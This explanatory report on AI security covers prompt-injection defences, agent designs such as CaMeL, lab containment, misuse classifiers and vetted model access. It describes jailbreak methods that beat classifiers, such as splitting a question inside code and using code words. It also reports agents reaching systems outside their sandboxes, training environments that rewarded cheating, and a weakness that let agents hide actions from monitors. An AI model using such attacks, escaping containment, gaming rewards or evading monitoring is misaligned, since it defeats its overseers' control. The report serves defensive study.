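Fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences in the top row and 2% against Meta SecAlign. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, and the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them.

The results show that a determined attacker with enough time can usually get through these defences, which the original tests barely revealed. The 96% figure does not mean that 96 of every 100 malicious emails would work, because each automated attack could try many versions and learn from the results. Against the filters, the attackers could also see the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which a real attacker often can't. The team used different tests for different defences, so PIGuard's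 lower figure does not prove that it is the best of the twelve.

Part of the explanation is in the formula for adversarial training, where the "max" makes the computer search for a new worst case as the model changes. Earlier classifier defences that trained on a fixed collection of altered pictures failed against new attacks, and Nasr and colleagues think that training language models on known attacks repeats this mistake. Searching for new attacks during training is harder with text. A developer can define a small change to a picture as 8 steps per colour value, but an attacker can rewrite a message completely, so there is no obvious Δ to search.

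Another problem with filters is that successful attacks often look like ordinary business messages. Nasr and colleagues say that catching these attacks would mean blocking many more legitimate messages. They still consider filters useful against careless or opportunistic attackers, if nobody relies on filters alone.

Meta SecAlign is the clearest case because both research teams tested it. In the fidelity study by Hermon and colleagues, it stopped 99.3% of fixed attacks but made the two Llama models delete the inserted text an average of 22 percentage points more often. In the other study, it failed against adaptive attackers 96% of the time. Hermon and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test adaptive attacks, so their security figures are probably much too high for a determined attacker, but the deletions happen regardless of who is attacking.

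A reviewer given a security score should therefore ask who carried out the attacks, whether they knew how the defence worked, how many attempts they had, and whether any skilled people attacked it by hand. Nasr and colleagues warn that even good answers can show only that the testers failed to break the defence. Where a successful attack would do serious harm, the developer also has to limit what the model can do once it is following an attacker's instructions.

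## Restricting what AI agents can reach

Limiting what a misled model can do matters most for agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks with tools such as email, a calendar or a bank account. The model chooses an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. Any result may contain text that an attacker wrote.

### Sending Bob a document

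Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting. An ordinary agent reads the meeting notes to find Bob's email address and the document's name, then fetches the document and sends it. If an attacker has added a line to the notes telling the agent to forward the user's private files, the agent may do that too.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, recalls his 2023 proposal to split an agent's job between two models. One plans the work and uses the tools but never sees text from outside, which the other reads without access to any tools. The system stores the reading model's output under a name such as "email-summary-1", and the planning model can pass that name to a tool without seeing the contents. A hidden instruction to forward files then fails because the model that reads it can't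 send anything.

An attacker can still change what the reading model reports. If the notes contain a false address for Bob, the reading model may return it, and the planning model will send the document there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out this flaw in a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind and proposed a design called CaMeL to fix it. CaMeL would handle the request like this:

1. The planning model sees only the user's request. It writes a short program: find the notes, extract the document's name, extract Bob's address, fetch the document, send it.
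2. A separate model with no tools reads the notes and supplies the name and the address.
3. The software that runs the program tags each piece of data with where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the notes, which somebody else could have edited, so it counts as untrusted.
4. Before sending anything, the software checks the tags against the user's rules. If the user already trusts that address, the document goes. If not, the user has to approve it.

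The tags follow rules known as information-flow control, which *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) traces to the 1970s. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. Anything made from several secret sources may go only to people who may read all of them. If Ann and Bob may read a budget, and Ann and Carol may read a salary list, a summary of both may go only to Ann.

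This protection works even if the system does not recognise an attack, because the false address still came from the notes, however cleverly the attacker words it. But it depends on rules that users have to write and maintain, as Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge. A user who marks every address in the company as trusted has no protection against an attacker who controls one of those addresses. The rules also govern only the agent's actions and don't check whether its reports are true, so an attacker could still make the reading model write a misleading summary.

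The design also has a privacy benefit. Reading text is easier than planning, so a small model on the user's own computer might handle the reading. Willison notes that the company running the planning model would then never see the user's emails.

### What CaMeL costs

Researchers often test such designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, workplace messaging, travel and office work. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared several defences on it, using OpenAI's GPT-4o as the agent's model:

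| Defence | What it does | Benign utility | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Repeated prompt | Repeats the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Attack detector | Uses a separate model to spot attacks | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Tool filter | Removes tools the task should not need | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| Sanitizer | Uses a second model to rewrite tool results without suspicious instructions | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |
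| CaMeL | Fixes the plan in advance and tags the data | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack. It completed 29 percentage points fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking, and slightly more under attack. If these figures are right, attackers would have to target about 87% of a user's tasks before CaMeL completed more of them than an undefended agent. The reason to use it is therefore to prevent serious harm, such as an emptied bank account, which is much worse than a failed hotel booking.

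The CaMeL figures are its designers' published results, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. The benign figure has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. A much smaller loss is also cited. In that result, an agent with CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The comparison reported here does not confirm that smaller loss. A buyer who hears either figure should ask which model and which version of CaMeL produced it.

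CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent, so a company that pays by the token would pay nearly three times as much. On two of AgentDojo's four groups of tasks, CaMeL took about 2 hours 20 minutes, compared with 56 minutes for the simpler defence that Bhagwatkar and colleagues favoured.

### Which tasks fail

How well a fixed plan works depends on how much the user has left for the agent to find out. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, divide requests into three kinds:

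- **The request contains everything.** The user asks the agent to change an address and gives the new one.
- **The details are elsewhere.** The user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the amount and payee are in a file.
- **The actions themselves are elsewhere.** The user asks the agent to do everything on a to-do list on a web page.

CaMeL can plan the change of address in full. It can also plan to pay the bill, but the payee's details come from a file, so the user may have to approve the payment. It can't plan the tasks on the to-do list, because the plan would depend on text that the planning model isn't allowed to see.

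A fixed plan can also fail because of ordinary faults. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of a missing software component and an outdated connection to another service. An ordinary agent would notice the error and try something else. Debugging is especially hard to plan because a programmer rarely knows at the start which files will need to change.

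Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan, according to Xiang and colleagues, so the benchmark probably understates what CaMeL would lose on programming and other unpredictable work. Those 6 tasks can account for only about 6 of the 29 points that CaMeL lost. CaMeL may have failed some of the other tasks only because no one was there to approve an action.

Xiang and colleagues want agents to be able to revise their plans, but allowing revisions gives outside text a way to influence the agents. They suggest having another model judge each proposed change from only a short, structured description. An attacker would have less room to mislead that judge than one that reads whole web pages. Their position paper does not test the idea, so its cost is unknown.

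### How often a person has to approve

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, think the usual comparison overstates how much usefulness an agent loses under designs like CaMeL. Earlier studies counted a task as a failure if the protected agent needed permission for any step, but let the undefended agent act without permission. In practice, many companies don't give undefended agents that much freedom. GitHub Copilot's chat assistant, for example, can read files without asking but asks the user before doing anything more consequential.

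A fairer comparison counts the approvals. Kolluri and colleagues define the completion rate at k as:

completion rate at k = tasks completed with at most k approvals each / all tasks

At k = 0, the agent works alone. With no limit on k, the formula gives the ordinary completion rate. Another measure is the total number of approvals an agent needs on the tasks it completes.

They tested four agents on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model. The first asked for approval before every consequential action. The second was the same agent with tagged data, so it asked only when an action would break a rule. The third, FIDES, is an earlier Microsoft design that also hides untrusted text from the planning model, as CaMeL does, but lets the model read the text under tighter limits on its later actions. The fourth, their new design Prudentia, tells the planning model the rules so that it can avoid breaking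 them.

| Agent | Approvals needed in total | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Same agent with tagged data | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

The totals are averages over five runs. The agents completed similar shares of tasks when there was no limit on approvals. By this measure, tagging the data helps the user, because the agent can do more without supervision. But an owner who would have let an undefended agent work without any approvals still loses tasks or has to start approving actions.

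Fewer approval requests are also safer if people pay more attention to each one. People who see constant requests tend to start clicking "yes" without reading them. Willison points out that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent email in 2025 when he was jet-lagged. Kolluri and colleagues assumed in their tests that people would approve the right actions and stop attacks, so their results don't include these mistakes.

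Prudentia avoids some approvals by asking the user to vouch for a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions. That one decision then matters much more, because a user who skims the email and misses a harmful eleventh task approves that task as well.

On a different benchmark, in which an agent comments on or votes for posts on imitation websites, Prudentia needed no approvals and no attacks succeeded. Attacks diverted the ordinary agent in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and the website. With every model, Prudentia also completed at least as many tasks as the ordinary agent, because hidden instructions no longer distracted it. But the benchmark had only two ordinary tasks, and neither required the agent to act on anything it read, which made them easier to protect than most real jobs.

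### Retests with adaptive attackers

Most of these results come from tests against fixed lists of attacks, which made earlier defences look much better than they were. In 2026, Ma and colleagues retested ten defences on five models, using attacks that adapted to each defence. Their attacker had a small budget and could see only whether an attempt had succeeded, so a well-funded attacker would probably do better.

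Filters that look for suspicious text did badly. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent's model, the success rate of attacks rose from 0% to 28.0% against PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% against another filter, DataFilter. PIGuard and a third filter, ProtectAI, also removed text that the agent needed, so it completed between a quarter and a half fewer ordinary tasks.

Defences that restrict the agent's actions held up better, but their costs differed widely:

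- **CaMeL** was the most effective overall. It also lost the most ordinary tasks on four of the five models.
- **DRIFT** plans from the user's request but lets a model decide whether to change the plan. Adaptive attacks succeeded 6.4% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, up from 2.6% for fixed ones. It cost 18 points of benign utility on that model and about 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5.
- **Progent** limits which tools the agent may use and updates the limits as it works. Adaptive attacks succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, and it cost at most 7 points on any model.
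- **ROPE** allows a sensitive action only if its details can be traced back to the user. It also cost at most 7 points.

Progent and ROPE look like the best value for an owner who can tolerate an occasional successful attack. But several of the people who ran this test are also on the team behind ROPE, so an independent result would be more persuasive.

Test results also depend on the model. Fixed attacks succeeded only 0.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no added defence, so almost any defence will appear to work on that model. An owner could add DRIFT and lose a third of the agent's completed tasks while seeing hardly any change in how often fixed attacks succeed.

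Open-ended requests, in which the user leaves the choice of actions to outside text, were the most dangerous. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 87.5% of the time for these requests and at most 64% of the time for the other two kinds. An attacker who adds an item to a to-do list doesn't need to make it look like a command to the agent, because every item on the list is already a task. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate to 11% or less even for these requests, often by limiting the agent to reading, which would also prevent it from doing most tasks on a genuine list. A user can avoid some of this trade-off by copying the items into the request.

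### When a simple defence gets a perfect score

The Sanitizer in the AgentDojo table is a kind of firewall between the agent and its tools, and it is much simpler than CaMeL. A second model reads each tool result and removes anything that looks like an attacker's instruction before passing the result to the agent. The Sanitizer needs no fixed plan or rules from the user. It scored about 20 points higher than CaMeL on ordinary tasks and stopped every attack.

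Bhagwatkar and colleagues treat this partly as a warning about the tests. They found attack success rates at or near zero on three of the four benchmarks, and traced much of this to weak attacks and poor scoring. In one AgentDojo task, the attacker's text replaced the bill that the agent was meant to pay, so no agent could have completed the task. Another test marked an agent as failing if it sent an extra message along with the right one. Agent Security Bench, another of the benchmarks, forced the attacker's tools on the agent. When the researchers let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from more than 70% to about 9%, even without a defence.

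They then attacked the Sanitizer with methods that adapted to it. On AgentDojo's workplace messaging tasks, the attack success rate rose from zero to 30%. PromptArmor, a similar defence that had also scored close to zero in its published tests, reached about 75%. This kind of firewall suits an agent that sorts a newsletter inbox, where it prevents a lot of trouble with little overhead, but an agent that can move money needs a limit that still applies when the second model makes a mistake.

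### Lockdown Mode

An owner can also leave an agent's ordinary design alone and offer a more restricted version to the people who need it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced an optional setting of this kind for business, education and healthcare customers. OpenAI began offering it to personal accounts in June.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop an attacker from getting private information out of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, explains that it turns off or limits these features:

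- Live web browsing. ChatGPT can use only saved copies of pages, which may be old or missing.
- Deep research, which gathers information from many sources to write a report.
- Agent mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user.
- Images in ordinary answers, including images from the web. Users can still upload pictures and generate new ones.
- File downloads for data analysis, although users can upload the files themselves.
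- Network access for code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace.
- On personal accounts, live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps, where these conflict with the setting's protections.

These limits hold whether or not the model detects an attack. If browsing uses only saved pages, a misled model can't send a secret to an attacker's website by visiting it. OpenAI also disabled some features completely because it could not give a strong guarantee for them.

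In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can still read an attacker's instructions in an uploaded file or a saved web page, and these may cause a wrong answer. Information could also escape through an app that is still connected or by a method not yet discovered. In large organisations, the protection depends partly on which apps administrators keep available. Users can turn the setting off for a single chat, and it does not change network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

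Lockdown Mode is not the default, fairly clearly because of what it disables. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft*, ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. OpenAI aimed the setting at a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and considers it unnecessary for most users. Someone planning a holiday needs current prices and has little that a skilled attacker would want, while a lawyer with a client's confidential papers might gladly do without live browsing.

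Because users choose whether to turn the setting on, people who don't want the protection don't lose any features. But it works only if people at risk know that they are, and a user may switch it off for exactly the chat that needs both private files and the live web. OpenAI's announcement and help page don't report how many attacks the setting stops or how many ordinary tasks fail because of it, so the list of affected features is the best available guide to what users give up.

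For everyone else, OpenAI puts an "Elevated Risk" label on some features that connect to the network, including internet access for Codex. It explains the danger before users turn these features on, and leaves them to decide whether to accept the risk.

### Containing agents inside the laboratories

Developers also have to restrict agents that they are still training or testing. In 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reached outside systems that the companies had assumed were isolated from their test and training environments. Both companies then added stronger containment, and much of the burden was the time this took.

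Many of the delays affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI described its delays in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic gave its account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| Company | What stopped or changed | For how long |
|---|---|---|
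| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Some smaller experimental training runs | Still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks, with some still paused on 31 August |
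| Anthropic | Changes to the environments used in its main training runs | About a month from April |
| Anthropic | The normal work of roughly 150 product engineers | From April, with most teams finished by early summer |

The two April measures began before the July incidents and had other causes. Anthropic froze its training environments mainly because some rewarded cheating, and it found problems in more than 10% of the environments. It moved the engineers to security, reliability and privacy because its defences were not keeping up with its models and its own use of agents. It also moved researchers, and product teams stopped work on most new features.

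Anthropic acknowledges that even this large effort overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, where the incidents it reported in July took place. The 1976 satellite planners faced a similar danger with their ground stations. The number of engineers who worked on security is a poor measure of how much of the system they covered.

Developers use evaluations to find out what a model can do before releasing it, so pausing them to make testing safer also delays information about the model's dangers. OpenAI tried to limit this delay by moving safety and alignment research to its more secure systems first.

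Some costs continue after the pauses end. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the model activity it monitors, though this varies widely by type of work. Staff aim to receive an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. If the alert is among the most serious, they have another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. A false alarm may therefore stop a training run, but waiting for certainty could let an agent operate outside its restrictions for hours.

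OpenAI warned that the monitoring on its Astra model would sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A person using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review the action and continue, but a task that runs through another company's software stops.

OpenAI wrote on 18 August that the stronger security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither company has given a total financial cost for its delays, and nobody knows how much more progress the research would have made without them. Both companies also have a reason to advertise their caution after embarrassing incidents. The dates are more useful evidence than the companies' descriptions, and they show that adding containment to work already under way can delay a leading laboratory for weeks.

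Despite the August measures, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September after another incident. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked, and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that the pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had its own agents attack the new defences and fixed the flaws they found.

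On 22 October the research groups METR and Redwood Research said a review earlier in the year had found several further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they had not checked the fixes.

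## Filtering misuse and giving vetted users a less restricted AI model

Containment helps when somebody has misled an agent or the agent goes wrong by itself. It does little when the user is the attacker and wants the answer itself, such as instructions for making a nerve agent or code for breaking into a hospital's network. Developers train their models to refuse these requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks that get around the training. Some developers therefore add a classifier, a separate AI system that reads the conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous.

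### How the filter works

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, described a filter that Anthropic built against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers made it in three stages:

1. They wrote a "constitution", a list in plain English of what the model may and may not help with. It may explain school chemistry, for example, but not how to buy or purify restricted chemicals.
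2. An AI model with no training in refusing harmful requests wrote sample requests and answers of both kinds. Other software translated and reworded the samples and disguised some of them with known jailbreaks.
3. The developers trained two classifiers on the samples, and added ordinary harmless conversations so that the classifiers would learn to leave those alone.

The first classifier reads the user's request. The second scores the answer as the model writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also blocks more honest users.

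Sharma and colleagues tested two versions of the filter, and their results are easy to confuse. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack the first version and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly every dangerous question in a field. About 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more, and none found a universal jailbreak. But this version refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

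The second version was much milder and covered only chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to less than 5%. In a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The team tested it against a prepared set of attacks, not against people trying to beat it, and adaptive attackers have since defeated many defences that did well in such tests.

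The contest also exposed a fault that testing the classifiers alone would have missed. One participant seemed to have succeeded completely, but the team found that the surrounding software had released up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged a problem.

### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported two ways to get past the older design. An attacker could scatter pieces of a forbidden question through a harmless-looking computer program and ask the model to reassemble it, or have the model answer in code words, such as calling chemicals "food flavorings". These tricks also made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack of this kind and to 32.3% with another. The difference between the two suggests that a cleverer attack might reduce the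 model's capability even less.

The code words worked because the classifier checked the answer without the question. In the new design, one classifier checks both together. This made attacks harder but took about 50% more computing than the older system, so the team added a first check called a probe. It applies a simple formula to numbers the model has already calculated while writing its answer, so it takes almost no extra computing. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the full classifier, and the system used both scores to decide whether to block. A false alarm from the probe therefore uses a little more computing, instead of blocking a user's answer as the older classifiers' false alarms did.

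The two papers measured the results differently:

| | 2025 filter (second version) | 2026 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Under 5% of prepared jailbreaks succeeded, down from 86% | People found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts |
| Refusals | 0.38 percentage points more, in 5,000 conversations | 0.05% of requests, over a month of real traffic |
| Computing | 23.7% on top of the cost of running the model | 3.5% of what an older filter used |

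None of the three rows is a like-for-like comparison. The 2026 test counted an attack as a serious weakness only if it got usefully detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, so a filter could leak one answer many times without adding to the count. The older design had 13 such weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up three or four on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The new filter is probably stronger, but a single weakness is too little data to estimate by how much.

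When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured it themselves, it refused only 0.073% of real traffic. The new classifier's refusal rate is about a third lower than that. They also make a comparison that seems to show a sevenfold improvement in refusal rates. The reduction in computing is much clearer, since the new classifier uses roughly a fortieth of the computing its first version needed.

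The most useful advance is that the team measured refusals and resistance to attack on the same system. People attacked it for an estimated 1,736 hours and found no universal jailbreak. In 2025, the strong resistance to attack and the low refusal rate came from different systems. However, all the researchers work at Anthropic, and they acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

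### Why most blocked requests can be innocent

If attackers are rare, even a very accurate filter will block more honest people than attackers. Suppose a developer receives a million requests, of which 100 are malicious. A filter that catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.05% of the rest will block 95 malicious requests and about 500 legitimate ones.

- It stops 95 malicious requests and misses five.
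- It also blocks 0.05% of the other 999,900 requests, or about 500.
- Of the 595 blocks, 95 are correct, which is about 16%.

If the false positive rate is 0.38%, the filter blocks about 3,800 legitimate requests, and only about 2.4% of its blocks are correct. The general formula is:

share of blocks that are correct = m × c / (m × c + (1 − m) × f)

Here m is the share of requests that are malicious, c is the share of malicious requests that the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate. Catching every attack would raise the 16% only to about 17%, while halving the false positive rate would raise it to about 28%.

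A developer should therefore not treat a block as proof of bad intent. Banning every blocked user in the first example would remove about five honest people for each malicious one.

The filter may still be worth having, even though it blocks about five legitimate requests for each malicious one it stops, or 40 at the higher rate. Preventing a serious attempt to make a chemical weapon easily justifies blocking 40 legitimate requests, but hiding instructions for picking a lock probably doesn't. The filter's value also depends on how many of the malicious requests would have led to any harm, which nobody knows.

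The five requests that get through matter less if the attacker needs many answers. In the 2025 contest, the best participant got fully detailed answers to at most six of the ten questions. If someone has a 60% chance of getting each answer, the chance of getting all ten is about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration, because real steps vary in difficulty and one jailbreak may unlock several. The argument is weaker for hacking, where a single working attack program can do a lot of damage.

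### Who loses the answers

Filters wrongly block some users more often than others. Someone planning a holiday will almost never set off a weapons filter. If life scientists sent 10,000 of the million requests, and all 500 mistaken blocks were among those, the filter would wrongly block 5% of their requests, a hundred times the average rate. Sharma and colleagues found that the extra refusals were more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

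Anthropic accepted this drawback on a much larger scale in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A session can contain many requests, and some of the blocks were correct, so this figure can't be compared with the 0.05%. When the filter blocks a request, a less capable Claude model answers it instead. This greatly reduces the harm of a mistaken block for most people, but it is little help to a specialist who chose Fable because the weaker model was not good enough.

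Biologists were worst off, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmless and dangerous work can look the same. For example, scientists have to grow a germ to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. Anthropic said that holding the model back until it had a more precise filter would have delayed everyone else by weeks or months.

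In August Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts and retrained it. In Anthropic's tests, the new filter passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Students, clinicians and people asking about their lab results benefited most. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable still was not usable for professional biology research or drug development, so the people who most needed a frontier model for biology still did not have one.

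Security staff have a similar problem because they often have to attack a system to test whether it is safe. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models.

The burden on users has since fallen. Fable 5.2, released in November, blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the protection is as strong as before, though it is judging its own filter.

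### One model with two sets of safeguards

Better filters cannot help users whose legitimate work is what the filters are meant to block. Anthropic and OpenAI offer less restricted versions of their models to such users after vetting them. Lockdown Mode does the opposite, giving tighter limits than the default to users who choose it.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026. The *System Card* (2026) for the pair states that they have identical weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Fable is open to everyone and has strict filters for cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is only for vetted users and has looser filters in those fields. Anthropic kept this arrangement in the next version, released on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

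Because the weights are the same, any difference in performance comes from the safeguards. Fable 5.1's filter triggered consistently on every cybersecurity test, so the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the results were nearly identical to Opus 4.8's own. The public therefore got almost none of the new model's improvement in the kinds of hacking those tests measure, although Fable 5.1 could still look for flaws in source code. Outside the blocked subjects, the loss can be very small. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a test of scientific computing tasks on which Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%.

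One weakness of this arrangement is that the public product contains everything the restricted one does, so anyone who defeats Fable's filter gets most of what Mythos offers. The model's training still makes it refuse many plainly malicious requests, but it is meant to help with work that could be used for attack or defence. Anthropic said in September that it had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1, and described breaking the safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

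In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported that a jailbreak technique for Fable 5 had prompted US export controls. The controls also interrupted access to Mythos 5, including for customers who had passed the checks. Poireault reported that a new classifier blocked the technique "in over 99% of cases", but this figure is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block other techniques.

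### Daybreak

The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 September that only a small group of testers, including the US government and companies that protect critical infrastructure, could use the model's full cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak, its programme for security professionals.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published in August, set out two levels of access. Daybreak Blue removes the outside filters from general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI has trained specially for security work. OpenAI measured how often each would respond to advanced requests, such as getting past a login or linking several flaws into one attack:

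| Model | Access | Requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ordinary | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filter made almost no difference to these requests because the model itself still refused them, and only new training changed that. An attacker who got past the filter on GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore still face the model's own refusals. Those refusals also mean that OpenAI has to train and maintain a separate model for vetted users. The test provides little evidence about Blue's value for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code, which the model would do but the outside filters sometimes block.

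A model can also complete a request without answering it well. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to GPT-5.6-Cyber's shorter reports. Still, OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber to find two previously unknown flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web programs, and reported them to Google. The model range has probably changed since August, because Anthropic's November comparison includes a newer model called GPT-6 Cyber.

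### How the companies check users

OpenAI verifies the identity of each Daybreak applicant and requires a legal statement about how they will use the model. It restricts them to approved uses and monitors what they do. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that makes it much harder to take over an account with a stolen password.

Anthropic gives vetted users less restricted access through two programmes, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. In an earlier account of how it exempted users from its classifiers, Anthropic said staff vetted them by hand, checking whether the organisation was legitimate, whether it followed the company's policies, and how well it protected its information. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 6 October that the cyber programme would have three levels of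 access, so that teams can apply for the level that suits their work.

In mid-November, vetted users paid the same price for Mythos 5.2 as the public paid for Fable 5.2, but they gave up some privacy. By default, Anthropic keeps their conversations for 30 days to check for misuse, which could be awkward for a security firm handling a client's unpatched flaws. Some customers with an existing agreement that Anthropic would store nothing could keep that agreement while the company prepared a system that monitors for misuse on the customer's own storage.

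Vetting justifies looser filters because it lowers the base rate of malicious requests. Suppose it reduces them from 100 in a million to one in a million. The filter in the earlier example would still block about 500 legitimate requests, and only about one block in 500 would be correct. In practice, it would block far more legitimate requests, because security staff constantly ask about attacks.

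A single dishonest or careless member can still do much more harm than an ordinary user. Someone could also steal a member's account or bribe an employee. One of OpenAI's sample requests is for a program that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and reads the browser's saved cookies. Daybreak Red helps with it, and the program would be as useful to a thief as to a tester. OpenAI acknowledges that looser safeguards add risk "whether from misuse or misalignment", where misalignment means the model doing things its users did not want. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was somewhat more likely than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it could not check, so a member can more easily get it to do things a system's owner has not allowed.

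### Who gets in

Vetting also lets a few companies decide who may use the best defensive tools. Large organisations have the staff and paperwork to pass, and Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* names Accenture, IBM and Cisco among the partners OpenAI admitted. For biologists, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* says OpenAI's standard safeguards cause "high friction for some researchers". The program accepts only selected institutions that have service agreements with the company, so a capable scientist at a small laboratory may be unable to apply.

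Access can also depend on an organisation's country. eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) reported that only certain US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 at launch. A hospital in another country faces the same attackers without access to the model. Anthropic's page for Mythos 5.2 includes no such limit and refers only to vetted organisations.

The companies' main reply is that defenders need a head start, and that opening the models to everyone would arm attackers too. They have also tried to spread the benefits. OpenAI has promised $1 billion of subsidised Daybreak access over six months for groups such as local governments, community banks and nonprofits. Individuals can apply to Daybreak too. Anthropic's Claude Security uses Mythos to scan a customer's code for flaws and track the repairs. Any business on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without joining the cyber programme,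 because the product limits what the model does instead of checking who the user is.

Claude Security seems the better option for a small organisation that only wants its own software fixed, because using it requires neither a security team nor vetting. It doesn't help an independent researcher who studies other people's software, or a biologist. The subsidy lowers the price, but applicants still have to be accepted.

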